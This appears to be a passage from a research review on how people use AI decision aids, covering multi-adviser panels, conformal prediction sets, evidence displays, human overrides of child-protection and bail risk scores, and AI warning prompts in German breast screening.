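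More AI advisers don't always lead to better decisions. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted someone's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. Three advisers led to better decisions than one on income (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and on dating, but not on reoffending. Five advisers did not lead to significantly better decisions than one on any task.

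If advisers were each right 70% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five. These advisers had learned from the same data, so their mistakes must have overlapped. People also made poor use of the larger panel. When it split three to two, they were no more accurate after seeing the advice than before.

### Lists that grow when the model is unsure

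A list that always contains three diagnoses is longer than necessary when the model is almost certain. A prediction set instead varies in length, and it comes with a guarantee about how often it includes the right answer. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers.

Suppose a hospital wants its sets to include the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time, and has records of nine past patients. A real hospital would use many more. With invented numbers, the method works like this:

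1. For each past patient, look up the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. Say these are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%.
2. Subtract each from 100% to get an error score: 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 55, 70 and 90.
3. Multiply the number of patients plus one by the desired coverage, and round up if necessary. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth-smallest score, 70, becomes the threshold.
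4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with an error score of 70 or less, which means every diagnosis that the model rates at 30% or more.

If the model gives a new patient an 85% probability of pneumonia, 10% of heart failure and 5% of chronic lung disease, the set contains only pneumonia. If the probabilities are 45%, 40% and 15%, it contains pneumonia and heart failure.

If the new patient is drawn from the same population as the nine others, the error score of the correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It doesn't exceed the threshold in eight of those places, which is why the guarantee is 80%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although a poor model will produce longer sets. But the 80% is an average over all patients. The sets could include the right diagnosis less often for patients with a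 rare disease, and the guarantee no longer holds if the hospital starts to see a different mix of patients.

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such sets on 450 people. The participants identified objects in photographs that appeared for about a fifth of a second, emotions in online comments, or the type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers tuned the sets to include the right answer about as often as the top three did. On all three tasks, people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw the top three answers. On emotions, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4%.

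The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, so much of their advantage may come from leaving out alternatives when the model is confident. Nobody in the experiment saw only the model's top answer every time, so the results don't show that sets are better than single predictions.

Whether people with the model's help beat the model alone depended on the task. On emotions and names, the model's top answer was more accurate than people with any kind of help. On photographs, people without help were already better than the model, and the sets improved them further. The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern for synergy.

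A set also leaves out information that a doctor could use. If it contains pneumonia and heart failure, she can't tell whether the model gives them probabilities of 45% and 40% or 65% and 30%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a set is therefore not well defined, and that its advantage over other ways of showing uncertainty is unclear.

### Evidence without a recommendation

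A more radical proposal is to stop recommending answers. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest.

Miller argues that current tools resemble Bluster, which recommends an answer. A recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, whereas experts typically use intuition to narrow a problem down to a few options and then test each against the evidence. A tool like Prudence would support that process, and because it makes no recommendation, people could not follow one blindly or reject one out of hand. Miller intends this approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where the decision-maker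 is accountable and has time to explore.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates how strongly each fact supports each option:

weight of evidence = log [ P(fact | option) / P(fact | all other options) ]

A positive weight supports the option and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 60% of expensive houses are very well built, compared with 15% of other houses. Good construction is four times as common among expensive houses, so it has a weight of log 4 = 1.39. If 20% of expensive houses and 40% of others have no fireplace, the lack of one has a weight of log ½ = −0.69. A well-built house without a fireplace has a total of 0.69, which doubles the odds that it is expensive. If a third of all houses are expensive, the odds rise from 1:2 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%. Adding weights assumes the facts are independent, so related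 facts, such as good construction and a good kitchen, may count twice.

In one set of experiments, people recruited online estimated whether houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about that answer. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third saw the evidence about all three price levels and no recommendation. People in the third group made more accurate decisions than those who saw a recommendation. They followed the model's mistakes less often, but rejected its correct answers slightly more often.

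This supports Miller's proposal, but compared with the first group's display, the third group's both left out the recommendation and added evidence about the other options. A group that saw the recommendation along with all the evidence would have shown which change mattered. An attentive participant in the third group could also have worked out the recommendation, because the three price levels were equally common in the data, so the model's answer was the one with the highest total weight.

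People who saw all the evidence also relied on it more than the other groups did, and relied less on their own background knowledge. That may do little harm when amateurs estimate house prices. But Miller wants tools that make better use of human expertise, and a doctor who focuses on the displayed evidence could neglect something only she has noticed.

More of these tools have been built for experts than tested with them. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents software that shows the evidence in an image for and against different skin-cancer diagnoses. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that this approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

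In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied what doctors do with different kinds of AI information when treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They regard everything on the screen as a cue that may help a doctor think through the case. These cues include a recommended plan, unusual features of the case, what other doctors did, and the patient's predicted risk under a plan the doctor selects.

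In one study, researchers interviewed and observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud while working through complex cases with eight types of cue. Some cues helped physicians resolve a contradiction, while others led them to consider an alternative or settle on a plan. Physicians valued cues that fitted their current goals and added to what they already knew. The researchers recommend concentrating on parts of treatment where physicians have discretion and practice varies.

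The study didn't measure whether patients would have done better, and with sepsis nobody can be certain at the time which treatment is best. Still, it shows a limit of experiments that measure only how often people follow advice. If a cue leads a physician to consider an alternative and then reject it for good reasons, such an experiment would record no effect.

### What comparison costs

Comparing several opinions can take longer, and on a busy ward even a small delay for every patient adds up. Lu and colleagues found that people spent more time on each film review when they saw second opinions from workers who often disagreed with the model. Cresswell and colleagues found no consistent effect of prediction sets on speed, perhaps because a short list saves some thinking but takes time to read.

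Disagreement can also leave people confused. When Tsuchiya and Baba's five advisers split three to two on someone's income, participants' confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and their accuracy did not improve. Lower confidence could still be useful if it led people to ask a colleague or order another test, but these participants could do neither.

A less obvious drawback is that people can use a range of opinions to justify the answer they already favoured. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants recorded an answer before they saw any advice, so the results show how much difference it makes when one adviser agrees with the participant. The table covers cases in which at least two of the three advisers disagreed with the participant.

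| | Gave up a wrong answer: no ally | Gave up a wrong answer: one ally | Kept a right answer: no ally | Kept a right answer: one ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

One supporting adviser made people much more likely to stick to their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. Whether this helps or harms them depends on how often their first answers are right. A long list of diagnoses carries the same risk of reinforcing a wrong first answer, because it is more likely than a short one to include the diagnosis the doctor already favours. The AI synthesis in the physician trial partly addresses this risk by criticising every diagnosis, including the physician's own.

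Designers could also limit comparisons to cases where they are most likely to help. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that people don't mistake agreement for proof. But users who know this rule could infer agreement whenever the tool shows a single verdict. A bigger problem is that people who see a conflict have reason to be careful but no indication of which verdict is more likely to be right.

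### The model's record on similar cases

A track record can supply that missing information if it is specific enough. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 272 participants saw an AI's performance reported in one of five ways. Reporting how well the AI had done on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when it was confident but wrong. Reporting only its overall accuracy, which the researchers call the most common approach in practice, did not.

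Suppose, for example, that a tool is right on 80 of 100 X-rays and a doctor working alone is right on 70% of them. If she knows only the tool's overall accuracy, she has the same reason to trust it every time, so she does best by always following it, which gets 80 right. But suppose she also knows that 70 of the X-rays come from the radiology department, where the tool is right 95% of the time, and 30 come from portable machines at the bedside, where it is right only 45%. She can then follow the tool on the first 70 and use her own judgement on the other 30. If she is equally good at both kinds, she can expect about 66.5 + 21 = 87.5 correct answers, more than she or the tool would get alone.

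People in the study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. This suggests that a local track record can be useful without explaining how a model works. It gives people a reason to treat one case differently from another, which the explanations in the used-car experiment apparently did not.

The main practical problem is finding enough similar cases. If a tool was right on six of the ten most similar patients, its true accuracy for such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Including more patients makes the estimate steadier, but the added patients are less similar. Someone also has to decide what counts as similar, and the hospital has to know whether the earlier predictions were right, which it often won't if a warning changed the patient's treatment.

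Where those records exist, a tool could show that the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications conflict, and also how often the overall verdict was right in earlier conflicts of that kind. Mishra and colleagues propose testing whether people override wrong advice more often when they see a signal of reliability alongside the conflict.

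## Overrides in child-protection call screening and bail decisions

A warning that a recommendation may be unreliable is useful only if the person who sees it can override the recommendation. Some organisations let staff do this freely, while others ask for a written reason or a supervisor's approval. Child-protection agencies and bail courts have used risk scores for years, so researchers can study thousands of real overrides.

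### A report in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. State law requires the county to investigate any report that alleges child abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly concern neglect and number more than 8,000 a year. Staff either "screen in" one of these reports, and an investigator visits the family, or "screen it out".

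*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how a county screens child-protection calls. A call screener takes the report, looks the family up in the county's records and recommends a decision before running the scoring tool. A supervisor then sees the case, the recommendation and the score together, and makes the final decision.

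For each child in the household, the tool estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. It draws on records of earlier reports, courts, jail and other county services, and converts the probability into a score from 1 to 20. Staff see only the highest score in the household. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, set out what happens next:

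- If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, a high-risk notice replaces the number. The default is to investigate, and staff need a supervisor's explicit approval to screen the report out.
- If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, a low-risk notice recommends screening out. Staff can investigate anyway without special approval.
- In all other cases, staff see the number and no recommendation.

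The county has changed the exact cut-offs over time, but the rule is designed so that overriding the tool to leave a family alone takes more effort than overriding it to investigate them. The approval requirement adds less scrutiny than it seems to, because a supervisor decides every case anyway. It changes the default and requires the supervisor to document a reason for departing from it.

Most of the research concerns the first version of the tool, which also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that prediction in 2018. WESA (2023) reported that several people had filed civil rights complaints about the tool at the urging of US Justice Department lawyers. The tool is still in use, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing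 harm". The department's *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024) defines the outcome more precisely as removal by a judge. The difference matters for overrides because a child can come to harm without being removed, and a court can remove a child for other reasons.

### When the score was wrong

For more than a year after the launch, the tool gave some families the wrong score because database queries sometimes returned zero when the family did have a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done when the displayed score was too high or too low. Most of the errors were small, but some wrongly triggered or suppressed the high-risk flag.

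| Reports | Screened in |
|---|---|
| All reports with a high-risk flag | 66% |
| Reports flagged only because of an error | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, recalculated score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, all others | around 30% |

Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken flags, compared with 34% of all flags. They were better at compensating for scores that were too low. More than half of the underrated families that investigators visited were offered services, compared with 15% of the other families whose displayed scores fell in the same range. So the additional investigations mostly reached families the agency then judged to need help.

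Screeners may have investigated the underrated families more often without noticing that any score was faulty. They had heard the allegation and could still look at the original records, which were correct. A screener who ignored the tool completely would also have investigated these families more often, because their records looked worse. The study does show that the staff had not replaced their own reading of the case with the tool's score.

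Staff did not ignore the tool either. Before the launch, they screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a high-risk flag, and afterwards they screened in 71%. But they were about equally likely to screen in a report that should have had a flag when the fault had hidden it, so something besides the flag may have contributed to the rise, such as a general shift in how staff used the records.

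The tool did not explain its scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues see two ways an explanation could have changed the outcome. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, since a screener who had just read about three earlier investigations would have wondered why the tool counted none. But she might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, and then the error would have affected her own judgement as well as the score. Designers can therefore test any explanation interface by giving staff an explanation built on wrong inputs and seeing whether they still check the source.

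Experience may also matter, since these screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced call screeners followed the scores more closely than senior colleagues who had done the job without the tool. Following a correct score more closely may be an improvement, but an office where everyone has trained with the tool could cope worse when it fails.

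### What the screeners knew

Cheng and colleagues visited the intake office in July 2021, watched staff at work and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. One family had a score of 20, the highest possible, largely because of its history with county services. The screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody and there was no home situation to investigate. Another report came with a low-risk notice but alleged that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medication. An earlier report had made a similar allegation, and the screener planned to override the notice and recommend an investigation.

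In both cases the screener had information that the tool did not use. The score reflects a family's recorded past, and the staff said it did not properly account for the new allegation. They also thought it overestimated the risk for families who relied on public services and underestimated it for those who paid for private ones, because a private therapist's notes never reach the county's database.

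The tool estimated what would happen over two years, whereas screeners asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether a parent was on drugs, or whether the child was alone. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, found that this mismatch affected how much staff relied on the tool, as did their knowledge of the context, their beliefs about what the tool could do, and pressure from the organisation. Organisational pressure makes the override rate harder to interpret, because a screener may follow a score she disagrees with to avoid having to defend herself.

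Overrides also changed the racial make-up of the families investigated. Cheng and colleagues compared the actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family with a score of 15 or more. The county never let the tool decide alone, so this policy is only a benchmark.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone would screen in | 71.0% | 50.9% | 20 points |
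| Staff screened out instead | −22.3 | −17.6 | |
| Staff screened in instead | +13.1 | +19.5 | |
| Actual decisions | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

(The figure of 19.5 is calculated from the study's totals; its text gives 29.5%, which doesn't match them.) Staff disagreed with the tool in both directions and for both groups, but the net effect was fewer investigations of Black children and slightly more of white children. Several said they paid no attention to race. They may have narrowed the gap unintentionally by giving less weight to a family's history with public services, since Black families in the county have more such history. Others deliberately allowed for the possibility that people report Black families too readily. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) repeated the analysis with updated data from the county, and the main result held.

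Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool reduced the disparities produced by people. Before its introduction, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in reports about Black children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller, and among high-risk reports it shrank by 6 points, or 65%. This is compatible with the finding that staff using the tool had a smaller gap than the tool alone would have had, because Rittenhouse and colleagues instead compare staff using the tool with staff before it was introduced.

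The high-risk default probably explains part of the improvement. Staff had been screening out high-scoring white families more often than Black families with similar scores, and the default made it harder to treat the two groups differently. The overall gap widened again in later years, but the reduction among high-risk reports lasted.

Two of that study's three researchers helped develop the tool. The before-and-after comparison could also reflect other changes in the county, although the researchers found no sign that the gap was already shrinking before 2016. A smaller gap isn't necessarily better for children, so they also checked for mistakes. The share of reports that staff screened out and that ended with a child in foster care within six months fell by 22% for white children and 11% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both.

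### Free overrides in Colorado

Several agencies in Colorado adopted similar tools. As part of the work there, researchers and child-welfare screeners designed Sibyl, an interface meant to explain the score (*Sibyl*, 2021). The screeners had trouble trusting the model and did not know what to do when they disagreed with it. They were also uneasy about reducing a complicated family situation to one number. Of the explanations they considered, the researchers focused on a list of feature attributions for the individual case.

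For the family with the jailed child, such a list might have shown that the score of 20 came mostly from past use of services. The screener could then have dismissed the score for a specific reason instead of a general suspicion. The list could not have covered the new allegation, which the score left out. *Sibyl* tested the interface with 13 experts and 12 non-experts, which is enough to learn whether people find it usable, but not whether it helps them make better decisions about children.

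*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a much larger, randomised trial of the score itself, covering 4,681 reports in Larimer County, Colorado. The county's tool was modelled on Allegheny's, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20. Team members didn't have to look at it, and they needed no reason or permission to disagree with it. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where they could.

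Children whose cases were handled by workers who could see the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group. A broader index of harm, built from hospital records, also improved by 0.05 standard deviations. The agency investigated about 30% of reports and did not investigate more when the score was available, so the benefit must have come from choosing different families to investigate.

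The teams investigated more children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer who were in better health. Surprisingly, they did not choose more families with high scores, and the score alone did not distinguish the two groups of children. Grimon and Mills analysed the notes from the meetings and concluded that the score changed what people talked about. It summarised the family's history, so the team no longer had to piece the history together from several databases and could spend its few minutes on what had changed at home. The gains were largest in complicated cases and those where the team had written down doubts.

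In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of such discussions among caseworkers at another Colorado agency, in Douglas County. The caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When their decision differed from the score, they explained that the tool put too much weight on the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed the decision. They did not object to the tool on principle. The trial shows that a score can improve decisions that don't follow it, so the tool could have been useful to this office even though the override log alone would suggest it wasn't.

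In the terms used earlier, the trial directly measured a positive augmentation effect. Synergy is less certain because the trial had no group of families whose cases were decided by the tool alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what such a policy would have achieved and concluded that people with the tool would probably have done better than the tool alone, and better than under a rule forcing them to investigate every high-scoring family. Serious injuries are rare, so the 21% is based on a small number of children. The estimated reductions in racial and other disparities were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

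In a second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) gave supervisors in Northampton County a risk score for some of 4,752 referred children, to help them decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. This time decisions moved towards the score, and the children at highest predicted risk received more foster care and services. Fewer of the children were the subject of later maltreatment reports. Such reports are weaker evidence than hospital records, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people had been reporting. Still, staff kept their discretion in both trials and both found benefits for children, although decisions tracked the score only in the second.

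### Bail and the outcomes that nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Tools for this decision predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The court finds out within months whether either happened, but only for defendants the judge released, so an override that keeps someone in jail is hard to mark as right or wrong.

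Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases, with these invented results:

| Tool recommends | Judge decides | Defendants | Missed court or rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Release | Detain (override) | 100 | unknown |
| Detain | Release (override) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Detain | Detain | 140 | unknown |

Her override rate is 16%. Whether her 100 harsh overrides were wise depends on how many of those defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if released, which isn't in any record. If 40 would have, she spotted a danger that the tool had missed. If only 10 would have, the group was no riskier than the people she released, and she jailed 90 people who would have come to court and not been rearrested.

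Even the overrides with known results are hard to assess. The 60 defendants whom she released against the tool's advice failed at a rate of 20%, twice that of the 700. But the tool had rated them as riskier, so the fair comparison is with the 140 whom she detained. If those 140 would have failed at a rate of 40%, she chose safer defendants to release, but if their rate would also have been 20%, her choices were no better than chance.

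This is called the selective-labels problem because the decision itself determines which cases get a label, meaning a known true outcome. More data of the same kind doesn't solve it, because the outcome is also unknown for each additional defendant who is jailed.

One way to estimate how often detained defendants would have failed if released is to compare judges. Suppose a court assigns cases roughly at random, so that all judges see similar defendants. A strict judge releases 60 out of 100, and 6 of them fail. A lenient judge releases 80 out of 100, and 10 fail. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the 20 extra defendants, whom the strict judge would have detained, account for 4 failures, a rate of 20%. Researchers can then compare this with the rate the tool would have achieved. They still have to extrapolate for defendants whom every judge detains.

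In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed quasi-experimental methods and applied them to bail decisions in an American city. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random ones. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

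The evidence on why those few judges did better is only suggestive. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less strongly to striking but uninformative events. The Allegheny screeners also used information the algorithm lacked when they overrode a score because the child was already in custody. Judges may have less information of this sort, since they have only a short hearing and an impression of the defendant, while call screeners have a detailed and recent account of what is happening in the home.

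The study is the strongest evidence against leaving overrides to individual discretion, but it measures success by pretrial misconduct. A judge who releases a mother so that her children have someone at home may knowingly accept a higher risk. Such decisions can explain some overrides that look like errors, but they don't easily explain why so many judges' overrides resemble random choices.

Following the tool more often doesn't reliably improve decisions either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election were much more likely, shortly before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards, they returned to their old habits. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges were probably just more worried about press coverage, though their override rate would have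 made them look more disciplined.

A randomised trial compares whole groups, so researchers don't have to guess what each detained defendant would have done. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran one, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). In randomly selected cases, the judge received risk scores from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, along with a recommendation. This made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky. As Grimon and Mills point out, only one judge took part, and one judge can't represent the rest if 90% of judges override badly and 10% do it well.

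Child protection also has a selective-labels problem, because when the tool would have investigated and the staff did not, nobody knows what an investigation would have found. Cheng and colleagues calculated that following the tool alone would have been right in 51.0% of cases, compared with 46.5% for the real decisions. They counted an investigation as correct if the child was later removed from home or soon reported again. This measure favors the tool, which was trained to predict those outcomes. The agency's involvement also makes removal more likely, since, as one screener remarked, only the agency can remove children. The tool's lead of 4.5 points could therefore be too large or too small.

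The Colorado trial largely avoids this difficulty. A hospital records a child's broken arm whether or not an investigator visited the family, so Grimon and Mills had outcomes for the families the teams didn't investigate as well as for those they did. An agency that wants to know whether its staff override well should look for a similar outcome, one that someone outside the agency records and that can be observed whatever the staff decide.

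### What different override rules do

Children were safer because the Colorado teams could override freely, but most of the bail judges used their wide discretion badly. The benefit of letting people override therefore depends on the information and judgement they bring. The Colorado teams may also have benefited from deciding in groups, where colleagues can question a weak reason. Grimon and Mills found larger gains in equity when bigger teams used the tool.

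Even without any rule about overrides, the wording on the screen can make some decisions easier than others. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges risk less blame for leniency when they can point to the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime after release. An agency that displays only a score gives its staff less protection from blame, but also puts less pressure on them to decide a particular way.

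Asking for a reason leaves a record that someone can check later, and the record is more useful when the reason is specific. A reviewer can confirm "The child is already in custody", whereas "professional judgement" fits any case. With the kidney-disease alert, a reviewer could check whether the doctors who said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement did so. People can also decide first and find a reason afterwards, as they often seem to have done in Douglas County. None of these studies compared the same staff with and without a requirement to give reasons, so they don't show whether the requirement improves decisions or mainly discourages people from disagreeing.

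The evidence for approval rules is better, but mixed. In Allegheny County, racial disparity fell most where the default and the approval requirement applied. Staff still overrode a substantial share of high-risk flags, so the rule did not make the recommendation binding. De-Arteaga and colleagues put that share at 34%, while Cheng and colleagues found 21% using a different sample and a longer period. Such a large difference between two careful studies of one office is another reason not to set targets for the override rate.

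An approval rule can protect a tool's recommendations even when they get worse. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes what happened in American immigration detention after June 2017, when the government's risk tool stopped recommending release. Officers overrode its recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before. Their supervisors then became more likely to reject the releases officers proposed, so the approval step further enforced compliance with the tool. In Allegheny County, by contrast, supervisors discussed doubtful cases with the screeners and were themselves willing to disagree with the score.

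An approval rule makes most sense for the kind of override that does the most damage when wrong, provided the tool has proved more accurate than staff in those cases. Allegheny County requires approval for decisions not to investigate a high-scoring family. This protects children from being overlooked but harms families who are investigated needlessly. A county more worried about those families could also require approval to investigate despite a low-risk notice.

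Whatever its rule on overrides, an agency learns more if it also reviews cases in which staff followed the tool. Reviewing only overrides teaches staff that only disagreement attracts attention. Allegheny's workflow is a good starting point because the screener makes a recommendation before she runs the tool. If the software saved that recommendation, the county could see which decisions the score had changed and compare their outcomes with those of cases where the screener kept her recommendation despite the score.

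The bail results suggest going further and tailoring the override rule to each judge, so that those with a good record could override freely and others would have to consult a colleague. A court would need many decisions per judge and a way to estimate unobserved outcomes, and it would have to respect every judge's legal power to override, whatever their record. An easier first step would be to tell each judge how the defendants they released against the tool's advice fared, compared with similar defendants released by colleagues.

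## Warnings shown after the person has judged: breast screening and primary care

The bail judges and child-protection supervisors saw the tool's output before they decided. Second-look prompts appear after the person has decided, and only when the tool's output differs strongly from that decision, so most decisions go ahead without interruption. German breast screening has used this design on a large scale, and a group of Kenyan clinics has used a similar one.

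### A second look at mammograms

Germany's screening programme is for women aged 50 to 69. Two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman's breasts. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. A commercial tool called Vara MG scored every woman's images. Radiologists who used Vara's own viewing software worked like this:

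1. The worklist shows a "normal" tag beside the scans that the model finds least suspicious, which are a little under 60% of the total.
2. The radiologist opens a scan and reads it with no further help from the model.
3. If she finds it suspicious, it goes to the consensus conference and no prompt appears.
4. If she passes it but the model ranks it among the most suspicious 1.5%, a warning appears with the suspicious region marked on the image.
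5. She keeps her judgement or changes it. If she changes it, the conference discusses the scan.

This is only partly a two-step workflow, because radiologists see the "normal" tag before they read the scan. They can also infer a little from a missing tag. About 15 in every 1,000 scans would trigger the warning, all of them among the roughly 400 without a tag, so the chance of a warning is about 4% for an untagged scan, compared with 1.5% for all scans.

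At least one radiologist used Vara's viewer for 260,739 of the women. The prompt had these results:

| | Women |
|---|---|
| Model rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had passed the scan, so the prompt appeared | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her judgement | 1,077 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

The prompt appeared for about one woman in 117. Radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts, and the conference then dropped half of those cases. Of the women recalled after a prompt, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in this group. The prompts therefore led to fewer than two unnecessary recalls for each cancer, while the figure for all recalls in the group was about six.

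In all 204 cases, the radiologist who saw the prompt had already judged the scan normal. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would have missed these cancers without the prompt. That may be slightly too strong, since every scan had a second reader who could have flagged some of them.

The extra reading took little time. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans that triggered the warning and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a warning. Even if the warning caused the whole difference, it would have added roughly 76 hours across the study, or about 22 minutes per cancer.

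Radiologists got much less from overruling the "normal" tag. They sent 8,032 tagged scans to the conference, which recalled 1,905 women, only 20 of whom had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and the programme would still have found about 17% more cancers. Leaving those scans unread would have saved more than half of the reading work but missed the 20 cancers at that screening.

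### The comparison group

After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). It recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, so it seems to have found more cancers without recalling more women.

However, radiologists chose for each scan whether to use Vara's viewer, so women were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The radiologists could already see the "normal" tag when they chose. Some read all the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, for practical reasons such as better zoom and easier sharing of annotations at the conference. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of easy scans, with 59.4% tagged "normal" compared with 53.3% in the control group.

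The researchers discovered this while they were still collecting data, and had to change their analysis. The new method gives most weight to scans for which the choice of viewer was hard to predict from the tag and the pair of readers. It makes a considerable difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
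| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

More cancers were detected with AI, both before and after adjustment. Recalls were 16% higher with AI before adjustment and slightly lower after it. The adjustment is sensible, because radiologists differ in how readily they recall women and in how often they used the viewer. The researchers also checked the method with simulations and a placebo analysis, which found almost no effect where there should have been none. Still, the claim that AI helped detect more cancers without more recalls depends on this adjustment. Vara also employed some of the researchers.

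The count of 204 cancers is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a comparison between groups. It equals 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0.

Finding more cancers doesn't always benefit women. Of the additional 1.0 cancers per 1,000, about 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and sometimes never would. Of the 204 cancers found through prompts, 61 were this type. Nobody knows yet what happened to the women in the 1,156 cases where the radiologist rejected the prompt. If many of them develop cancer over the next few years, radiologists were too quick to dismiss the warnings.

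A randomised trial called MASAI gives some reassurance. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that among 105,915 women, those screened with AI had a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers (those found between screening rounds), as one would expect if AI helps radiologists find dangerous tumours earlier. But *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) describes a trial designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no worse than the standard method, so the 16% is weaker evidence that it is better. MASAI also used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, which is a different workflow from PRAIM's.

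### How many warnings are false

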